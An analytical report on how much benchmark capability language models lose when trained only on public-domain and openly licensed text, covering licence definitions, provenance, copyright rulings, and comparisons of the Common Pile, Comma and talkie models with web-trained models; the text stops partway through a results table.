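# How much capability is lost by training only on licensed and public-domain data

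## What is licensed and public-domain data, and how is a loss measured?

A large language model is a program that learns to write by processing enormous amounts of existing text. Most of that text comes from the public web, where most writing has an owner. Copyright applies automatically once original writing is recorded on paper or on a disk, so blog posts, film reviews and newspaper articles belong to people who mostly gave no permission for training. A few research groups have trained models only on text that no copyright covers or that its owners have released for anyone to use. How much ability a model loses under this restriction has financial and legal consequences, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the best-known answer.

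A House of Lords inquiry asked what options existed for building AI models without copyrighted works. In written evidence dated 5 December 2023 and public by January 2024, OpenAI (2024) replied that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It said that copyright now covers virtually every sort of human expression, including forum posts and scraps of code. It added that limiting training data to public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not produce a model that meets the needs of today's citizens.

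OpenAI's claim is close to a truism about ownership, but it covers much less than it seems to about permission. Wikipedia's articles are under copyright, and so are millions of programs that their authors give away. A developer could train only on these, with every owner's permission, and would still be "using copyrighted materials". OpenAI contrasted all modern writing with century-old books and left out copyrighted text that developers may use with permission, including text that OpenAI itself pays for. The same evidence lists information licensed from third parties as one of the company's three main sources of training data, and mentions a deal with the Associated Press. The claim is therefore hard to test without first settling which text a developer may use.

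### The ladder of restrictions

Developers can draw the line in at least five places. From strictest to loosest:

1. Public-domain text only. No copyright covers it, because the term has expired, because the law never granted one, or because the owner gave it up. Old novels fall here, and so does what US federal employees write on the job.
2. Public-domain and openly licensed text. Openly licensed text has an owner, and the owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This rule adds Wikipedia, the answers on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, a good deal of scientific writing and much of the world's free software.
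3. All of that, plus text licensed for a fee. A publisher lets one developer train on its archive, on terms that the two negotiate.
4. The public web minus opt-outs. The developer takes whatever its crawler (the program that collects pages) can reach, except from sites that have asked crawlers to stay away, usually in a small file called robots.txt.
5. The whole public web, whatever the sites have asked.

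Nobody owns public-domain text, and the owners of licensed text, including text under paid licences, have agreed to its use. A developer who trains on the web minus opt-outs assumes that owners who haven't opted out consent, while one who trains on the whole web uses text even when its owners have opted out.

The order is a little untidy in practice. Some of what publishers sell is not on the public web, so a developer who pays may hold text that a crawler never reaches. OpenAI gave access to otherwise inaccessible material as one of its reasons for seeking deals. Pirated books rank below every category in the order. The boundary of the public domain also differs between countries, and in the United States it advances by a year each January. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text in late 2024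 and trained models on it. They put the US boundary at books published before 1929.

### What makes a licence open

Many licences that look generous are not open. The usual test is the Open Definition, a short standard from the non-profit Open Knowledge Foundation. Version 2.1 dates from November 2015, according to Open Knowledge's *History* of the text. An open licence must let anyone use, redistribute and modify the work, alone or as part of a collection, for any purpose and without a fee. Open Knowledge's *Open Definition Development*, the working draft of the standard, also lists conditions an owner may set, such as requiring credit, requiring copies to keep the copyright notice, or requiring modified versions to carry the same licence (known as share-alike).

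Creative Commons, which publishes the most widely used standard licences for writing and pictures, offers some that pass this test and some that fail. CC BY, which requires only credit, passes, as does CC BY-SA, the share-alike licence that Wikipedia uses. The non-commercial (NC) licences fail because they exclude a whole field of use, and the no-derivatives (ND) licences fail because they forbid adapted versions, as Open Knowledge's *Non-Conformant Licenses* explains. The same page covers Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of mostly public-domain e-books, which attaches a licence to its files that restricts commercial use and is therefore not open. That licence applies only to copies that keep the Gutenberg name, so removing the name and the licence text leaves an open book.

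Kandpal and colleagues follow the Open Definition and exclude material under noncommercial (NC) and no-derivatives (ND) licenses. The KL3M corpus also excludes CC BY-SA material, and as a result it consists almost entirely of government documents. Wikipedia's text is licensed under CC BY-SA, so a corpus's rule on share-alike licenses can determine whether a model is trained on Wikipedia. This may be part of the reason when two "openly licensed" models score differently.

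An open licence is also weaker evidence of consent than it may seem. Someone who put a tutorial under CC BY in 2012 was probably not thinking of language models. Kandpal and colleagues concede this but point out that most open licences grant their rights in "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". That wording gives a developer a reasonable case for training on the work, though an author who dislikes AI may still feel wronged by a use they didn't foresee.

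### Provenance, and how a label can mislead

To apply any of these rules, a developer needs a record of each training document's source, owner and terms of use, known as its provenance. Two common mistakes make these records less reliable than they seem.

An open licence on a collection does not necessarily cover its contents. FineWeb, a large and carefully filtered crawl of the web, is released under an open licence called ODC-By. That licence covers the work of gathering and arranging the pages, but not the individual documents, whose copyright stays with whoever wrote them. Training on FineWeb therefore counts as training on web data.

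The other is licence laundering, in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under an open licence that its owner never granted. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, has no open licence on its users' comments. A copy of those comments circulates on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, but Kandpal and colleagues rejected it because they could not be confident that the licence information came from the copyright holders. An earlier corpus, the Open License Corpus, had included Hacker News conversations. Licence laundering can happen without bad faith, and the wrong label then passes to everyone who reuses the file.

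Automatic checks miss some licensing errors. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for Creative Commons markers and got many false hits, such as pages where the marker applied only to a photograph in a fully copyrighted article. They then inspected the thousand largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. For YouTube, they picked out more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material. They warn that errors may remain, because a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book, and an owner may change a licence after the collection date. Calling a corpus's provenance "known" means that its makers have done this kind of checking, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

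### The law in late 2026

Courts have not settled whether developers need copyright owners' permission to train on their works. In the United States, the answer depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without consent. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. That ruling, and one the same month in a case against Meta, rested on the facts of each case. But on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the first appeals court to take up AI training, upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Ross's tool generated no text, so the ruling does not decide the matter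 for chatbots. Sidney Stein, a district judge in Manhattan, may decide it at that level, since the parties in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). In the European Union, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice on 3 November 2026 that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training, though the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) stresses that such advice does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Owners can exclude their works from that exception by expressly reserving their rights, so opt-outs have legal force in Europe.

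The Ross case also suggests why benchmark scores might matter to lawyers. Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million public-domain court opinions, but it used Westlaw's summaries because that was quicker. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court's reply: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." If other courts adopt that reasoning, a developer who claims necessity will have to show that the freely usable text was not good enough.

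### Pretraining and the tests

The stage at which a corpus matters most is pretraining, the first and longest part of building a language model. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four bytes each in English. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the right token would have scored a little higher. Over a text of T tokens, training drives down the quantity

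L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*),

which is the average surprise at each next token. Engineers call L "the loss", a confusing name in this context, since it has nothing to do with the loss of ability that comes from leaving text out. A model can only pick up what its corpus contains in some form, whether that is grammar, the boiling point of ethanol or the usual way to fix a puncture.

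Researchers test what a model has learned with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Five recur in comparisons of licensed and unlicensed training data. MMLU has about 14,000 four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of an everyday scene and chooses among four continuations. In PIQA, it chooses between two ways to reach a small practical goal, one of which would not work. HumanEval has 164 short Python programming tasks, and software runs each answer to check whether it works. Evaluators often allow several attempts per task. Under "pass@10", a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

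Restricting a model's training sources can lower its score a good deal on one benchmark and not at all on another, and an average over both will hide the difference. An invented question in the style of MMLU is: "A firm in a competitive market finds that the price of its product has fallen below its average variable cost. In the short run it should (A) raise its price, (B) shut down, (C) expand output, (D) carry on as before." The answer is B, and any introductory economics textbook contains it. An invented question in the style of HellaSwag is: "A man turns a muddy bicycle upside down on the lawn and spins the back wheel. He (A) holds a rag against the chain as it goes round, (B) pours the lawn into a glass, (C) rides the rag to the finish line, (D) spins the mud until it is upside down." Textbooks don't explain why A is right. A model learns this from people describing ordinary activities.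 Kandpal and colleagues cite research that ties HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, and openly licensed collections contain little of that material.

Small differences in these scores should be read with caution. Guessing earns 25% on a four-choice test and 50% on PIQA, so a rise from 25% to 30% on a four-choice test is the first sign of knowledge, and a rise from 50% to 55% on PIQA may be just as modest. Scores also vary by chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 0.5, this is about 4 percentage points on HumanEval's 164 tasks and about half a point on HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 questions. A three-point gap on HellaSwag is therefore probably real, but the same gap on HumanEval could easily disappear with a different set of tasks.

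### Three measures of loss

The cleanest way to measure a loss is to train otherwise identical models on different data and compare their scores. Kandpal and colleagues did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus, with the same architecture, tokenizer and settings. Any difference in scores then comes mainly from the data, but not necessarily from the licences, because corpora also differ in how well their makers cleaned them and in what they chose to include. For example, a large part of the training mix that Kandpal and colleagues drew from their collection is computer code, which none of the tests in that experiment measured. Controlled comparisons are also expensive at larger scales. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model of 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs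 around 150 times as much computing as each of these runs, and researchers can seldom afford to repeat the larger run for every corpus they want to compare.

For larger models, researchers usually fall back on a budget-matched comparison, in which they train one model on permitted text and compare it with existing web-trained models that have the same number of parameters and training tokens. Kandpal and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter models this way with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, among others, and found their own models competitive. However, the training recipes differ as well as the data. The rival models date from 2023 and 2024, and a team that trains later can use better filters and training schedules, which may hide a deficit in the text itself. A budget-matched result is therefore good evidence that permitted text can produce a model of a certain standard, but rather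 poor evidence that unlicensed text would have added nothing.

Loss can also be measured as the distance from the best current model, which is what OpenAI's phrase "leading AI models" refers to and what a customer notices. This measure is the hardest to interpret because it combines the effect of the data with the effects of everything else that money buys. Kandpal and colleagues include one stronger model for reference, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size as theirs but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It beats their models on most tests, but they say no reliable comparison is possible because it was trained on 18 or 36 times as many tokens.

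The three measures can give very different results. Suppose a team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of openly licensed text, and it scores 48% on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Compared with | Its score | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| A twin with the same recipe, trained on a trillion tokens of well-filtered web text | 52% | 4 points |
| An older web-trained model of the same size and token count, with a cruder recipe | 48% | none |
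| The best model on the market | 93% | 45 points |

An advocate of open data could accurately report that the model matches its web-trained peers, and a critic could just as accurately report that it is 45 points behind. Comparing the model with its twin gives the best estimate of how much the choice of text lowered the score at this size. By that estimate, 41 of the 45 points have other causes, such as more parameters, more tokens and further training after pretraining.

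But some of those 41 points may be due to the licence rule after all, because permitted text is scarce. Suppose the same team can afford to train on 20 trillion tokens. The web can supply that much, but openly licensed text might run out after two trillion, and the model trained on it would then see the same documents repeatedly. The web-trained model might reach 70% and the openly licensed model only 58%, which would raise the loss from 4 points to 12 under the same rule. A comparison at one trillion tokens each cannot detect this, because both models have enough text at that size. Permitted text is already scarce at much smaller budgets than 20 trillion. When Kandpal and colleagues stretched their data to two trillion tokens, they repeated some sources up to 16 times, and they suspect that the repetition lowered the model's scores.

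## How do models trained on openly licensed text compare with web-trained ones?

Most of the evidence comes from the Common Pile v0.1, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text that Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025. They first compared it with other corpora by training small models that were identical except for their data. They then trained two larger models on it, both called Comma, and compared them with well-known web-trained models of the same size. The small models trained on open text scored about three points lower on average, and nearly all of that gap came from questions about everyday life. The Comma models appear to match the web-trained models on average, but only if the average includes two programming tests.

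### What is in the Common Pile

The collection has 30 sources. Code, patents and scientific papers make up most of it by volume. The rest includes court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books, open textbooks, wikis, question-and-answer sites and transcripts of YouTube videos.

Kandpal and colleagues had to check who had granted the licence in a different way for each source. For research papers, they used the licence recorded for each article and kept about 6.3 million from their largest source. They kept code only if every licence that detection software found in its repository was open. For open-access books, they compiled a list of valid licence statements by hand and kept a book only if one of them appeared in its opening or closing pages. In a volunteer archive of some 330,000 wikis, they dropped material from those that looked like licence laundering, such as collections of song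 lyrics. They inspected the thousand largest web domains by hand, and 537 passed.

They also excluded OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information is often wrong. They excluded text written by language models too, since nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that its operator may license freely. Even so, the Hugging Face page for the larger of the two models, *Comma v0.1-2T*, does not guarantee that every training document was openly licensed.

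Filtering then cut the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. Most of the reduction was in code, which fell from 4.8 terabytes to 0.26 because Kandpal and colleagues kept only 15 programming languages and, within them, only files that a classifier rated as educational and well documented. They removed non-English text, badly scanned pages, toxic passages and near-duplicates from the prose, and replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. They also ran a quality classifier on ordinary web pages, but set its threshold extremely low so that it removed only the noisiest ones.

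The last step was to decide how heavily to weight each source in the training mixture. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate small model on every source that was large enough, and the scores showed that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. Patents, the clearest case, made up over a third of the filtered text, but the team used only a quarter of them because their wording is repetitive and unlike ordinary English. The team repeated the sources that did well, and small ones it assumed to be good, up to six times per trillion tokens. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better than these judgements.

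| Source | Share of the filtered text | Share of the training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| US patents | 36.0% | 4.1% |
| Program code | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| Research papers (main collection) | 9.9% | 27.4% |
| Biomedical papers from PubMed Central | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 4.9% | 13.5% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 2.2% | 6.1% |
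| YouTube transcripts | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Foodista, a recipe site | under 0.01% | 0.01% |

The resulting dataset, which Kandpal and colleagues call the Comma dataset, is rather bookish. Scientific papers of all kinds supply about a third of the tokens. Recipes and YouTube transcripts each supply a tiny share, even though the transcripts include tutorials, product reviews and personal video diaries.

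### The controlled comparison

Kandpal and colleagues trained seven models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. Four of the corpora were collections of openly licensed text, namely their own Comma mixture and the earlier KL3M, Open License Corpus and Common Corpus. The other three, the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb, contain large amounts of unlicensed text. The Pile combines 22 sources and was released in the early 2020s by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. OSCAR and FineWeb are both drawn from web crawls, but OSCAR is much less filtered. Kandpal and colleagues also trained an eighth model on the Comma mixture without its small share of ready-made exercises, such as question-and-answer sets. None of the other corpora deliberately included such exercises.

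The table includes three tests that this report has not yet described. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, CommonsenseQA covers general common sense, and SocialIQA covers how people react in social situations. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Corpus | Published average | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
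| *Openly licensed* | | | | | | | | |
| KL3M | 36.2 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 38.0 |
| Open License Corpus | 37.3 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 27.4 | 38.5 |
| Common Corpus | 37.6 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 34.2 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 37.7 |
| Comma without exercises | 40.0 | 37.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| Comma | 40.8 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 38.0 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 39.4 |
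| *Largely unlicensed* | | | | | | | | |
| The Pile | 39.6 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 37.0 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| OSCAR | 40.9 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 27.6 | 30.4 | 39.7 |
| FineWeb | 43.7 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 40.3 |

The Comma mixture trails FineWeb by 2.9 points in the published averages. Those averages do not match the seven columns of test scores, which have means of 39.2 for Comma and 42.4 for FineWeb, a gap of 3.2. The published averages would fit if they included an eighth test on which every model scored between 50% and 53%. That test could plausibly be WinoGrande, a two-choice test that Kandpal and colleagues say they left out. The ranking of the corpora is the same either way.

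The results vary more across benchmarks than the average suggests. Comma ties with FineWeb on ARC's science questions and is slightly ahead on MMLU's exam questions, but it trails by 8.3 points on HellaSwag, 7.6 on PIQA and 4.0 on CommonsenseQA. These gaps are larger in relative terms when scores are measured from chance. On HellaSwag, FineWeb's model scores 23.2 points above chance and Comma's scores 14.9, or about two thirds as much. The proportion on PIQA is almost the same.

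The tie on MMLU is much weaker evidence than the tie on ARC. Both models score only four or five points above chance on MMLU, which suggests that models this small have hardly begun to learn the material, whatever their training text. On ARC both score 13 points above chance, so that tie is some evidence that openly licensed text can teach school science as well as FineWeb does.

Comma beats the Pile on five of the seven tests, including HellaSwag, even though the Pile contains copyrighted books and many web pages, so unlicensed text does not automatically give a better model. The paper's text lists HellaSwag among the tests on which Comma does worse, but the scores show Comma 4.1 points ahead.

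### The missing everyday text

Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the shortage of blogs, tutorials and hobby writing in their collection explains these gaps. Such writing is scarce there because most people who write about their gardens or explain how to unblock a sink have never attached a licence to anything, whereas many research funders require open licences, and programmers and wiki editors have long used them.

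The model trained without the exercises offers a little support for this explanation. The exercises made up only about half a percent of the mixture, yet removing them lowered the HellaSwag score by 2.3 points. Kandpal and colleagues suggest the exercises contained relevant material that the other sources lack. If so, small amounts of the right text might recover part of the loss. They did not test this directly by adding everyday writing to the mixture.

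OSCAR is a lightly filtered web crawl, so it should contain many blogs and hobby sites, but the model trained on it scores 40.8 on HellaSwag, less than a point above Comma's. The model trained on FineWeb, which also comes from web crawls, scores 48.2. Including the right genres is evidently not enough if they are mixed with menus, advertisements and spam.

This fits a second explanation that Kandpal and colleagues gave when they announced the collection, which is that FineWeb's makers started with a far larger pool of text and could discard more of it. The licence rule therefore seems to hurt models in two ways. It excludes most everyday writing, and it leaves developers too little text to filter strictly. Kandpal and colleagues began with 260 gigabytes of openly licensed web pages and ended with 58, even with their quality threshold set close to zero. The shortage should ease as people publish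 more under open licences, but most everyday writing will stay excluded unless bloggers and hobbyists start using those licences too.

### Why the earlier open corpora scored lower

The Comma mixture beats all three earlier collections on every test. No experiment isolates the reasons, but the contents of each corpus suggest some.

The oldest is the Open License Corpus, which Min, Gururangan and colleagues assembled from 17 sources for *SILO Language Models* (2023). Of its 228 billion tokens, 31% are science, 26% code and 16% Wikipedia, and most of the rest are legal text and online conversations. Books make up 1.3%, compared with 14% of the Pile, and there are no general web pages, which make up a quarter of the Pile. The Wikipedia portion covers 20 languages, and the non-English articles presumably do little to raise scores on English tests.

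Min and colleagues saw the effects of this narrowness in their own 1.3-billion-parameter models, which they trained on different subsets of the corpus. In fields the corpus covered, the models predicted text about as well as Pythia, a similar-sized model trained on the Pile, but they did clearly worse in others. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was the skewed range of subjects, more than the number of tokens, and tried to fill the gaps by letting the model look up copyrighted text while it was running.

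KL3M has the strictest rules and the lowest scores. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) describe a corpus of more than 132 million documents from 16 sources. They worry about contracts as well as copyright, because a licence can impose duties that apply even if a court decides that training is fair use. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, what the site's share-alike licence would require of a language model developer. The Foundation replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough. Bommarito and colleagues considered it difficult or impossible to credit the particular articles behind each output, so they left Wikipedia out.

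The government text that remains can teach a model a good deal about regulations and court procedure, but it contains few descriptions of everyday activities such as cooking dinner. KL3M's model scores 29.9 on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, which is five points above guessing. The collection has hundreds of billions of tokens and the model was trained on only 28 billion, so its low scores can't be due to a shortage of text and seem to come from a lack of variety.

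Common Corpus is the largest of the three. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report that it contains about two trillion tokens of government, cultural, scientific, web and code data, along with structured facts. They built it for multilingual models, and at least nine languages have ten billion tokens or more. Much of the cultural data comes from scans of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books and newspapers, which software often misread. The team wrote tools to correct the errors, but some originals had deteriorated beyond repair. When they compared the collection with the thousand most common web domains in FineWeb, fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped, which makes Common Corpus a useful supplement to web text but a rather weak substitute for it.

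Common Corpus probably scored low partly because some of its text is old and badly scanned. English-language tests are unfair to a multilingual corpus, but its English part alone still performed worst of nine corpora in a later experiment.

The corpora also differ in how reliable their licences are. Common Corpus draws on OpenAlex, the catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected, and does not keep full licence records for every document. Bommarito and colleagues say that even a cursory look reveals a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material in it. If they are right, Common Corpus's score somewhat overstates the performance achievable with properly licensed text of this kind.

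### An independent comparison

That later experiment is the best outside check on the Common Pile. In *open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025, current version 2026), Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues trained models on nine corpora with one fixed recipe. Their largest models have 1.7 billion parameters, as in the original comparison, but each was trained on 300 billion tokens, more than ten times as many. The web corpora include FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational pages. To check their recipe, the researchers also trained a model on C4, an older web corpus with simpler filters.

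| Corpus | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 77 | 48 | 67 | 26 | 57 |
| C4 | 67 | 34 | 68 | 26 | 55 |
| Comma | 63 | 36 | 53 | 27 | 50 |
| Common Corpus, English only | 61 | 32 | 45 | 25 | 47 |

Comma again does worse on HellaSwag, and by a larger margin than before, scoring 14 points below FineWeb-Edu and 15 below C4. On PIQA, it trails FineWeb-Edu by 6 points. These results come from different researchers using a different recipe, who gave the models ten worked examples before each HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC question, whereas Kandpal and colleagues gave none. The loss of everyday common sense is therefore unlikely to be due to one laboratory's settings.

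The tie on school science holds up less well. Comma matches C4 on the two ARC sets combined but scores 12 to 14 points below FineWeb-Edu. Models seem to learn science about as well from openly licensed papers and textbooks as from an ordinary sample of the web, but much less well than from web pages selected for educational content. This suggests that the first comparison slightly favored open text, because FineWeb was not filtered for the subject on which Comma did best.

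Nezhurina and colleagues tuned their recipe on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which may favour those two corpora. They warn against attributing the whole performance gap to licensing. A third permissively licensed corpus in their study, MixtureVitae, came within a point of FineWeb-Edu on average, but it includes a lot of synthetic text, which Kandpal and colleagues had ruled out.

### The Comma models and the claim of parity

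The two Comma models have 7 billion parameters each. Comma-1T was trained on one trillion tokens of the mixture, and Comma-2T on two trillion, by going through the same mixture about twice. Both training runs ended with a "cool-down", a final phase on the best sources in which the adjustments to the parameters shrink to zero. Kandpal and colleagues then averaged the parameters from ten points in that phase to get each finished model. Neither model has had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

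They tested the models on eleven benchmarks and compared them with budget-matched models trained on mostly unlicensed text. Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, test programming. The table gives the published average, a second average without those two, and the scores on four individual benchmarks.

| Model | All 11 tests | Without code | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
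| *One trillion tokens* | | | | | | |
| RPJ-INCITE | 48.6 | 56.4 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Llama 1 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 19.9 |
| StableLM | 54.0 | 59.9 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 45.2 | 23.1 |
| MPT | 54.3 | 59.7 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 30.2 | 27.3 |
| OpenLLaMA | 54.5 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 40.3 | 27.6 |
| **Comma-1T** | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
| *Two trillion tokens* | | | | | | |
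| OLMo Twin | 51.6 | 58.0 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 28.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama 2 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 45.8 | 26.1 |
| **Comma-2T** | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 49.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 58.8 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| *36 trillion tokens* | | | | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Kandpal and colleagues wrote in their announcement that Comma "matches the performance of models trained on unlicensed data". This is a fair description of the published averages, in which Comma-1T ranks first in its group and Comma-2T ranks second in its own.

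Without the programming tests, Comma-1T drops from first to fifth of six, a point behind Llama 1, and Comma-2T goes from 1.6 points ahead of Llama 2 to 1.5 points behind. Programming ability is useful and counts in the Comma models' favour, but code is among the easiest kinds of text to find under an open licence. The average without code is therefore a better measure of whether openly licensed prose can replace web prose, and on that average the Comma models fall slightly short.

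HellaSwag and PIQA account for that whole margin. If they are also excluded, Comma-1T averages 56.6 on the remaining seven tests against 55.1 for Llama 1, and Comma-2T averages 58.4 against 58.0 for Llama 2. Dropping a model's worst results always makes it look better, so this doesn't make Comma the better model, but it does show that its weakness is concentrated in a few tests. On HellaSwag, even RPJ-INCITE, clearly the weakest model in its group, beats Comma-1T by nearly eight points.

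Changes to the training recipe did not fix this weakness. Kandpal and colleagues trained two more models of the same size on about a trillion tokens, one with larger batches and the other with a different order of sources. They scored 62.9 and 60.8 on HellaSwag, and both scored just over 70 on PIQA. A second pass through the mixture did not help much either. Although Comma-2T scored 7.4 points higher than Comma-1T on MMLU, it gained less than two points on HellaSwag.

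Some of Comma's leads are less stable than its losses. Kandpal and colleagues say that Comma-1T beats budget-matched models on over half of the benchmarks, but the chart supporting this claim omits StableLM and OpenLLaMA. Against all five rivals, Comma-1T leads on five of the eleven benchmarks, two of them by half a point or less. Another lead is on ARC-Challenge, where Comma-1T scored 52.8 and StableLM scored 50.8. The two additional models scored 45.2 and 47.2 on that test, and Comma-2T scored 45.8 after twice as much training. Because the scores vary so much, a two-point lead is weak evidence that models learn science better from open text.

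Comma-1T's overall lead is just as small, at 0.2 points over OpenLLaMA. Before Kandpal and colleagues averaged the ten sets of parameters, the model scored 53.6 across all eleven tests, level with Llama 1 and behind StableLM, MPT and OpenLLaMA. The averaging added 1.1 points.

The web-trained models in the comparison date from 2023 and 2024, while Kandpal and colleagues could use later work on filtering, including a web-text classifier from 2024 and the code filters used for SmolLM2, a small model from 2025. A web-trained model with the same advantages would probably have scored higher than Llama 1 did. The closest available comparison is the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models, in which the model trained on the Comma mixture scored about three points lower than the one trained on FineWeb. The larger Comma models do not contradict that result, because none of the models they were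 compared with was trained on FineWeb using Comma's recipe. They show that by 2025 a developer with only permitted text could match what leading laboratories had achieved with unlicensed text about two years earlier, at the same model size and token count.

Comma-1T trails Qwen3 8B by 16.6 points, but Qwen3 had a far larger training budget, so the overall gap doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. About two thirds of the gap comes from MMLU and the two programming tests, on which Qwen3 is far ahead of every older model in the table, web-trained or not. On HellaSwag, however, MPT scored 77.6 after one trillion tokens and Qwen3 scored 77.0 after 36 trillion, which suggests that web-trained models of this size reach their limit early on this test. PIQA shows the same pattern. Comma's lower scores on these two tests are therefore more likely due to the kind of text it was trained on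 than to its small training budget.

Kandpal and colleagues called their release version 0.1 and promised bigger and better ones, but no larger Comma model appears to have been released by December 2026. The most closely related model is the smaller TinyComma 1.8B, which He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* describes its use as a safe model paired with web-trained models that might otherwise reproduce copyrighted passages.

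## What if a model reads only text that is out of copyright?

OpenAI told the House of Lords that training on public-domain books from more than a century ago "might yield an interesting experiment". Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, has since helped to run a similar experiment. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model of 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because the US public domain currently ends there. Copyright can last longer in other countries. Agatha Christie's novels of the 1920s are in the public domain in the United States but remain in copyright in Britain until the end of 2046.

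Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb with the same architecture and the same amount of compute, which makes the comparison a controlled one. It is also fairly large, since each run used about 70 times as much compute as the small models that Kandpal and colleagues trained on the Common Pile and rival datasets.

### How far talkie falls behind

Levine and colleagues sorted their benchmarks into language understanding, numeracy and knowledge, and plotted the average accuracy of each group against the computing used in training. Talkie does about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge, as expected, since its newest sources date from 1930. Asked to describe the world in 2026, it predicted steamships that would link London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930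 thinks our...* (2026). When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that were anachronistic in 1930, the gap between Talkie and its twin shrank by roughly half.

The other half is harder to explain, because a well-read person in 1930 could in principle have answered the remaining questions. Levine and colleagues suspect the causes are bad scans and a different mix of subjects.

Group averages also hide results on individual tests. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie on ARC's science questions and HellaSwag's everyday scenes. They compared it with TypewriterLM, their own model trained on text from 1700 to 1913; GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on text from before 1900; and two web-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Alibaba's much newer Qwen3-4B. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

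| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | HellaSwag, timeless topics only | Timeless topics in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
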